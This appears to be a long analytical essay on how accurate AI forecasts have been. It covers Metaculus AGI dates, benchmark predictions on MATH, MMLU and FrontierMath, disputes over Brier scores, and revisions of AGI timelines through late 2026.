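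The MATH result depended on chance, because Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June, the day the forecasts came due. The record a day earlier was still about 7%, so Steinhardt would have found the forecasters too optimistic if Google had published a day later. Their forecasts for the following years would still have been too low, because they had not expected scores above 50% until 2025. Timing does not explain the miss on MMLU, since Chinchilla had been out for three months.

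Hypermind's software may have contributed to the errors, because it limited how wide a probability distribution a forecaster could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result without the limit. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the Samotsvety group about $2,500 for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026, made with software that lacked this limit. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

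One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that few people had tried MATH when the forecasts were made, which was a reason to predict a wide range of scores. On Lambada, an older language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. So the forecasters could have known that scores on new benchmarks sometimes jump, even if they couldn't have foreseen Minerva.

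Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. In 2021 he had been surprised by how much progress the contest's forecasters predicted on MATH, and somebody had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was far too hard for any model. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal, but it fits the AI Impacts survey of summer 2022, in which researchers' forecast dates for general AI had hardly changed since 2016.

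#### The second year

By 30 June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared these results with forecasts from several groups, including Metaculus users and Steinhardt himself. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his July 2022 forecasts and the MMLU result at the 66th, both well within the range he expected. The Metaculus forecasts, made on the same day as his, were similar but slightly higher, and he judged them a little better than his own.

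The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but badly again on MMLU. By July 2022, after seeing Chinchilla, they had raised their MMLU forecast from 63% to 72.5%, which was still 14 points too low. Steinhardt said at the time that this looked wrong, because just combining the methods behind Minerva and Chinchilla would give about 74%.

July 2022 was also when the forecast date for the stronger question was at its recorded low of June 2036. If Metaculus users had overreacted to the spring's announcements, their benchmark forecasts should have been too high as well, and they were not. However, two questions are a small sample, and the people who forecast benchmark scores may not have been the ones who forecast general AI.

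Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then its superforecasters, then Hypermind. The tournament had asked about 2024, not 2023, so he judged its participants by how plausible their forecasts looked in light of Metaculus's a year later, which is partly why Metaculus ranked above them.

Superforecasters and experts in a forecasting tournament both underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the tournament's 38 resolved questions. Superforecasters had given the eventual results on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks probabilities of 9.3% and 7.2%, while experts had given them 21.4% and 25%. AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.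 Both groups had overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

### Was Metaculus near chance?

Benchmark scores are only one kind of AI question. In March 2023 Vasco Grilo computed statistics for 5,335 Metaculus questions, 199 of them in the site's "artificial intelligence" category. He based his remark under Leong's post about the site's record on AI on this analysis.

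According to Metaculus's own record, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 across all subjects and 0.237 in the AI category, averaged over the time each question was open. Grilo called the AI score close to random because it was near 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%. The AI score was 0.240 six months before resolution, based on 21 questions, and 0.254 a year before resolution, based on 13.

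Grilo also compared the community's forecasts with a tougher baseline. About 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions in the category had resolved as "yes", and forecasting that figure every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community. However, a forecaster would have needed to know the share in advance.

Grilo then checked which features of a question went with poor accuracy. Forecasts that had moved more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.28 on the AI questions. The correlation was 0.36 for excess movement, meaning movement beyond what the fall in uncertainty justified, which Augenblick and Rabin use to test for overreaction. This is weak evidence against the stronger question's date, which swung widely, because it rests on only 33 questions. Grilo also tested 17 features, so about one should have passed the usual 5% threshold by luck, and only excess movement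 did. Commenters offered an explanation other than overreaction, which is that a surprising event makes forecasters move a long way and also makes their earlier forecasts wrong.

#### The reply from Metaculus

Metaculus (2023) responded on 30 May in a post by its employees Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred. Grilo had used one of several categories that contain AI questions. Metaculus combined four of them, which gave 152 questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 about quantities or dates.

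| | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Quantities and dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Knowing nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to probability curves. It treats a forecast of a date as a series of yes-or-no forecasts (by 2030? by 2031?) and averages their Brier scores. Lower scores are again better.

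On the wider set of questions, the community's score was 17% lower than that of a constant 50%, compared with 5% lower in Grilo's category (lower is better). Metaculus added that picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average, whereas a constant 50% scores 0.25. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the community's score of about 0.207. Someone who answered either 29% or 71% to each of 64 questions would have to lean the right way on about 45 of them to match it, and choosing by coin flip would achieve that roughly once in a thousand tries.

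The reply also argued that even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets a poor score on hard questions. If an event has probability p, the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 30% and 0.25 when it is 50%. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, its score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of runs.

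The coin comparison shows that a score of 0.207 is compatible with good judgement, but not that the forecasts were useful. Someone who says 50% about every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about how any toss will land. The comparison also does not address the weakness that Dillon's questions reveal. If most developments miss their deadlines, a forecaster can lean the right way most of the time by always leaning towards "no". Metaculus did not compare its community with such a forecaster, so the community's improvement on 0.25 may partly reflect how often AI questions resolve as "no".

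Metaculus had the stronger argument in the narrower dispute, because its set of questions was larger and a score of 0.207 is better than chance. Its case is strongest for questions about quantities and dates, which are also closer in form to the two questions about general AI. The community's error on quantities and dates was 44% lower than that of a flat curve. When Metaculus resampled the questions to test the role of luck, the community did as badly as a flat curve in fewer than one in a thousand runs. However, a flat curve is easy to beat when anyone can see the latest figure and continue the trend. Mühlbacher acknowledged in the comments that the community had been overconfident in its worst forecasts on these questions.

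Metaculus was also assessing its own forecasts, and said its code was not yet tidy enough to publish. It warned that a good record across all AI questions did not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. The set included questions about export bans and laboratory funding, which a person could forecast well without knowing when a machine will be able to assemble a model car.

### Too low on benchmarks, too high elsewhere

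Brier scores don't show whether forecasts were too early or too late, because they penalize both errors alike. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined whether the forecasts tended to err in one direction. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Prieto worked, had commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus, with cash prizes and horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers.

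For each of the 69 questions, Prieto found the percentile of the forecast curve at which the true value fell. If forecasters are unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. Overall they were, but errors in opposite directions had offset each other. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain this.

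Dillon pooled AI questions of every kind and found that progress had been a little slower than forecast. Steinhardt looked at benchmarks and found that scores on the two most prominent had risen much faster than forecast. Prieto suggested that AI might be improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lagged behind, which may reconcile the two findings.

Prieto himself doubted that reading. Some of the non-benchmark questions, such as those about a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, had little to do with AI progress, since those machines mostly run scientific simulations. Counts of new papers over six months depend on conference deadlines. The largest misses on computing came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, probably caused by pandemic shortages and cryptocurrency mining. Replying to a question from Mühlbacher, Prieto said he was about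 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks up to then, and he expected that forecasters had already begun to correct for it.

The AI forecasts had an average log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions about quantities. If the logarithm is to base 2, the AI forecasts typically put 1.6 times as much probability density on the true value as a flat curve would, compared with 4.5 times for all questions about quantities. Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance".

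Mühlbacher objected to the comparison because many of the tournament's questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, while most questions on the site close much nearer the event. He also objected to Prieto's observation that only 70% of the forecasts had beaten a flat curve. Someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats a flat forecast only two times in three, because unlikely totals sometimes come up.

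Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction, not the community prediction, and most of his questions resolved before ChatGPT's release or soon after. He found no sign that forecasts made about two years ahead were worse than those made less than a year ahead. This is mildly reassuring, but two years is much shorter than the wait until 2040.

### The record since 2025

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026)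 concludes that its median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

A reader noted that the hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more of the 15 right about one time in twenty. With several laboratories trying, the chance that at least one would score this high by luck was greater. The score reached the level expected for 2030, but on its own it is weaker evidence of progress than that suggests.

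METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. When a survey of experts opened in April 2026, the best model stood at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

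People who expected general AI soon did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, who forecast results on five benchmarks a year ahead. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on two. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was seven points too high on a benchmark of software repairs, 13 points too low on one of ordinary computer use, and 20 points too low on one of cybersecurity.

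Forecasters made errors in both directions on questions other than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The underestimate of revenue counts against the idea that AI's practical effects always fall short of its test scores.

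### From next year's scores to a date decades off

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the people in that survey had a median date of 2030 for high-level machine intelligence. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose benchmark forecasts had been too low, had a median of 2050 for their own demanding definition of AGI, assuming it comes before 2100. The first group's better forecasts on benchmarks do not necessarily mean that it is right about the date.

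The evidence within each group gives little support for a link between short-range accuracy and long-range views. In the survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought the rest of the century would be. The tournament result concerns risk rather than dates, but there too, short-range skill did not settle a long-range disagreement.

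According to Epoch AI, two people can make the same accurate forecast of next year's test scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. One may think that a system that passes the tests will soon be able to run a laboratory, while the other thinks the tests leave out most of the difficulty.

There is also hardly any record of long-range forecasts. When Grilo looked, Metaculus had only eight resolved yes-or-no questions on any subject with forecasts made five years before they resolved. The community scored 0.278 on those, worse than always forecasting 50%. He found only one AI question with forecasts made even three years before it resolved.

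The errors in benchmark forecasts justified an earlier date for general AI, but how much earlier depends on which test a forecaster expected AI to pass last. In 2022, a forecaster might have expected AI to pass the stronger question's written tests in 2032 and assemble the model car in 2042. If she then learned that language models were improving twice as fast as she had thought, she would move the written tests to 2027 but keep 2042 for the whole question, because assembling the car would still come last. If she also decided that robotics would progress 25% faster as a result, the 20 years would shrink to 16 and her date would become 2038. The community moved its date from 2040 to 2033 between October 2022 and March 2023. To justify that change, a forecaster would have to believe that progress on the last test had sped up by about 70%.

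How much a forecaster revises her estimate should also depend on when she learned of the misses. DeepMind's comparison was public in March 2022 and Steinhardt's first results in July. Yet the stronger question's date moved seven years later between July and September, just after forecasters had the best evidence so far that they had been underestimating AI. This record therefore did not cause that summer's change.

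The forecasts on the weaker question can now be partly scored. In October 2022, the community's forecast implied a chance of a little under 30% that the question's criteria would be met by mid-2025. In March 2023, it implied about 50%. The question was still open in 2026, so unless a committee backdates the answer, the earlier forecast has a Brier score of about 0.09 on that deadline and the later one 0.25, where lower is better. This is only one event, and a forecast of 50% is never badly wrong. But in the months when GPT-4 was beating the benchmark forecasts by more than 20 points on MMLU, the community moved its forecast for mid-2025 in the direction that has so far scored worse.

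## 2024 to 2026: the dates stop falling while AI advances

The stronger question's median date was about 2032 at the beginning of 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026, although AI systems improved a great deal in between. During that period the date fell to April 2030 and rose to about mid-2033. By late October 2026 the dates on both questions had fallen again.

### Readings from late 2024 onwards

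| Date of reading | Weaker question | Stronger question | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | 1,523 on the weaker |
| 22 December 2024 | | 1 January 2032 | 1,437 |
| Around December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | | 1,554 |
| 30 December 2024 | 14 October 2026 | | 1,581 |
| 22 February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 | 1,499 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | | 1,663 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | | 1,674 |
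| Autumn 2025 | | about mid-2033 | |
| 15 March 2026 | | September 2032 | about 1,800 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | about 1,800 and 1,900 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | about 1,800 and 1,900 |

The first of these readings is probably from late 2024, because the weaker question had 1,523 forecasters then, fewer than at any later reading. The reading of 30 October 2025 mentioned earlier, with the weaker question's median almost a year ahead, does not fit the series. It was probably an old value, since it matches the date from the previous December.

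Both dates fell around New Year 2025. The weaker question's date moved a year earlier while 58 people joined. The stronger question's median fell from January 2032 on 22 December to April 2030 two months later, while 62 people joined. If those newcomers were also the most recent forecasters, they held a little over half the weight on each question, so they could have caused most of the drop by themselves.

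The pace of AI progress was also hard to predict at the time. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. His own forecasts were often halfway between the older trend and the faster one. If the community was divided over this, its forecast date could easily move a year or two in either direction as different people visited the page.

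Neither question had resolved by 26 October 2026. OpenAI had launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, outside evaluators disputed the claim. Even undisputed, the claim would not have resolved either question, because Metaculus's rules require developers to state credibly that their system could pass the tests the question specifies.

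### The passage of time

Between 30 December 2024 and 18 July 2025, the weaker question's forecast date moved from 14 October 2026 to 2 May 2027, which is 200 days later over a period of 200 days. The exact match is luck, but it means that the expected wait for weakly general AI had not changed, and that the date moved later only because half a year had passed without such a system.

A forecast date can stay the same while forecasters' opinions change a lot. The weaker question's date was 2028 in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and August 2028 in July 2026. If a forecaster gives every year the same chance of producing a qualifying system, the first date implies a chance of about 11% a year and the second about 28%. News over those four years more than doubled the implied yearly chance, but the date barely changed because no qualifying system had appeared. On the stronger question,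 the forecasts of March 2023 and July 2026 were also within about a year of each other, while the implied yearly chance rose from about 7% to about 11%.

The passage of time explains less of the stronger question's rise in 2025, from April 2030 to about mid-2033. The February forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival before October 2026, so perhaps 10% fell before the autumn of 2025. Removing that 10% and scaling up the rest of the curve in proportion would have moved the median later by a year and a half at most. The other half of the rise must have had another cause, such as a change in who was forecasting or lower expectations for robotics.

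In December 2024 the Metaculus community gave even odds that weakly general AI would arrive by 14 October 2026. The question was still open after that date, so the forecast was somewhat too early unless a committee backdates the answer. Todd concluded that almost every other kind of forecast from this period underestimated AI progress. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but by September 2026 the score was already 94%. As in earlier years, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, but their dates for general AI were not too late.

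#### A quarter of the forecast in the past

On 26 October 2026, the lower quartile for the weaker question was 23 September 2026, more than a month earlier, so Metaculus's users gave at least a 25% chance that somebody had already announced a qualifying system. Some of that probability may come from forecasts that nobody had updated. Some may be deliberate, because the answer can be backdated, and a person who thinks Astra could pass the tests should put probability on early September.

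A good part of the fall in the median since July, from August 2028 to September 2027, could come from people who thought that weakly general AI had already arrived, with no change in how soon the others expected it. A reader who is sure that no system had qualified by 23 September can drop the first quarter of the curve and take the median of the rest, which is the original curve's 62.5% point. If the probability between the original median and the upper quartile of November 2029 is spread evenly, that point falls in about October 2028, slightly later than the July median.

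The two questions had at least become easier to reconcile. Forecasters on a related question expected a superintelligence 28 months after the first weak AGI, which, added to the weaker question's median, gives about January 2030. That is ten months before the stronger question's median, whereas the gap had been about ten years when forum users complained about it. (Adding medians is only a rough check, and just 357 people had answered the related question.)

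### The tests against the systems of 2026

Most of the written tests are almost certainly within reach. In 2023, GPT-4 met or nearly met the required scores on Winogrande, MMLU and the SAT. A system that solves 94% of FrontierMath will pass a test of school mathematics. Programming was GPT-4's weak point, but by February 2026 Anthropic was earning more than $2.5 billion a year from Claude Code, which uses its models to write software.

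But these are inferences from other evidence, and the questions require specific results from one system, such as its scores on the APPS programming problems and in every MMLU subject. A laboratory gains little by publishing results on old tests that its customers no longer care about, and outsiders cannot check whether it stayed within the limit on SAT exams in its training data.

#### The video game

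The nearest evidence on Montezuma's Revenge comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a system has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to run every model, which lets a model keep notes and carry them forward. With different software that uses OpenAI's own methods of managing the notes, Astra scored 99.9% and needed about half as many actions per level as people did.

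This weakens the main objection to GPT-4, that it could not learn from experience. A model that can write down which ladder leads to which room does not have to learn in any other way. But ARC Prize's puzzles are closed and deterministic, while in the Atari game, a jump can fail if it comes a fraction of a second late. Astra's score doesn't show whether the model could respond fast enough when working from the picture on the screen. An AI company could probably find out in a few weeks, but it would gain little beyond settling a question on a forecasting site.

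#### The model car and the conversation

Live Science lists Astra's headline results as software engineering, the use of computer programs, mathematics and scientific research. All of these happen on a screen, so they have no bearing on the model Ferrari requirement. Todd had pointed out in 2025 that robotics was lagging, which could make the stronger question's criteria harder to meet than those for an AI that does remote office work. If forecasters think the Ferrari requirement will be met last, better language models should hardly change their date.

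The Turing tests require someone to recruit judges and human participants and, for the stronger question, to keep them in the test for two hours. The system also has to pass for a person, which is an unusual goal for a commercial assistant. A competent judge would recognize an assistant that answers any question about law or chemistry in seconds, so the developers would have to train it to seem slower and more ignorant than it is. It is quite possible that a 2026 system could pass with such training but that nobody has a good reason to provide it.

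For both questions, the date depends partly on when someone will bother to meet the criteria, and another AI record in mathematics doesn't change that. David Johnston made this point about Gato in 2022, and it applies more strongly now that AI is closer to having the required abilities.

Forecasters also allow for events outside the laboratories, and higher benchmark scores do not ease their worries about these. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the question page from March 2026, where users voted for the factors that would most affect the date. A Chinese war with Taiwan had 84 votes and strong US government regulation had 52, while no other factor had more than 16. The page lists both as making general AI come earlier, which is surely a mistake for later.

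### Forecasters who can be followed by name

The combined date could also have moved in either direction because different people were forecasting, even if nobody changed their mind. About 400 people joined the stronger question between February 2025 and October 2026. If none of the 1,499 earlier forecasters had come back, their forecasts would have had only about 1% of the weight by the end, so inactive forecasters cannot have kept the date from falling.

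An aggregate forecast can move just because its members have changed, so a chart drawn in April 2026 instead follows individuals who had published at least two dated forecasts of AGI. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier. In 2025, only Todd did, while several others moved theirs later. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The chart mixes different definitions of AGI, sometimes within one person's series, and leaves out people who never published a second forecast. Still, the individuals' dates generally moved later in 2025, as the Metaculus community's did, so new forecasters are not needed to explain the community's shift.

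#### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's forecasts are the easiest to follow because they publish their reasons. In April 2025 they and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and improve themselves very quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for this "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing the scenario. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April to 2033 in July, after the team corrected errors in its forecasting model.

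In December, AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Much of the delay therefore came from a change to the model rather than from disappointment with AI systems.

Critics had already taken the later dates as an admission of defeat. In November 2025, Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that even Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. Several newspapers then covered the new model, and AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage contained substantial errors.

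The dates soon moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that METR's measure of task length doubled every five and a half months. New models had followed a faster trend, so Kokotajlo now assumed four months and Lifland four and a half.

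Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thought an AI must handle before it could replace the programmers. He had required 80% reliability on three-year tasks, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one-year tasks. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, going from one year to three takes a little over six months. The lower requirement therefore accounts for perhaps a third of his revision, and faster measured progress for the rest.

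The Metaculus community did not follow them that spring. The stronger question's date was September 2032 in March and October 2032 in July. The forecasts are compatible because the two men were forecasting the automation of programming, which requires neither a robot arm nor a human-sounding chatbot. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Between July and October, a period that included Astra and large advances in mathematics, one Metaculus date fell by one year and the other by two. As in 2022, the totals don't show how many people changed their minds.

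#### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November METR published a report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. The blogger Zvi collected the reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland moved his forecast for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027, and Kokotajlo also gave 2027. Both assumed that nobody would deliberately slow development, which is not a condition of Metaculus's questions.

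Zvi thought the new dates were closer to the truth but that people should have adopted them months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration in public. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same complaint about Metaculus in 2022. Kokotajlo has a partial defence, because he had given only about a 4% chance to progress speeding up as much as it did, and a forecaster should revise a lot after seeing something he thought that unlikely.

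The evidence is hard to judge. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic removed the most important data from the report as commercially sensitive, and METR depended on the company for access. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that real work is messier than any benchmark. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October, in which the length of tasks its models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the revisions of April and November both relied on a measure that exaggerates progress.

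The latest Metaculus readings are from ten days before the METR report, so its publication had nothing to do with their fall.

### The expert panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts and superforecasters between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. That is 18 years later than the date on Metaculus's stronger question at the time, but the two define AGI differently. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), the survey's definition requires an AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, and to cost no more than five times as much as a person. It requires no robotics or Atari game, but an AI that passed all of Metaculus's written tests could still be mediocre at professional work such as accounting.

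The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80%. The two figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), so without the condition, the panel's date for an even chance of AGI would be later than 2050. Metaculus's median has no such condition. Comparing 2050 with 2032 therefore understates the disagreement in this respect, though the different definitions may overstate it.

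Lee compares the panel with the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. In October 2026, the *State of AI Report* predicted that AGI would come in 2027 but did not define AGI, so nobody will be able to say whether the prediction failed. Metaculus's criteria are odd in places, but they are specific enough that the question stays open when a company announces the AGI era.

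### How people retold the fall

Todd wrote in 2025 that the average Metaculus estimate of the time to AGI had fallen from 50 years to five over four years. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) repeats the 50-year figure, says the Metaculus date has moved from 2070 to 2033 since 2020, and claims that the compression is accelerating. When it was published, the Metaculus date was about three years later than it had been in February 2025.

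The starting point doesn't match the forecasts recorded in 2020. The forecast for the weaker question was then 2032, 12 years away. The stronger question opened that August and has no firmly dated reading before April 2022, so its forecast may have been near 2070 for a while when few people had forecast. But its date moved later throughout 2021 and had reached only the mid-2050s by early 2022. If it was ever 2070, it must have fallen by well over a decade before that rise began, so describing a single long fall omits the rise in between. ARK Invest's chart, which combines the two questions, also includes a forecast of 50 years.

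The forecast date for the stronger question was five years away in February 2025, but by that autumn it was nearly eight years away again. Describing the change as a fall from 50 years to five also omits the summer of 2022, when the date moved later by seven years.

The forecast date on the weaker question swung over the years, but in July 2026 it was only about four years earlier than it had been in 2020. The expected wait fell from 12 years to two, with six years of that drop due to the passage of time and about four due to the earlier forecast date.

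Todd's version fits the stronger question better from early 2022 onwards. That question's forecast date fell from the mid-2050s to October 2031 in the roughly eighteen months to July 2023. In July 2026 it was within a year of October 2031, so nearly all of the lasting change happened in those eighteen months.
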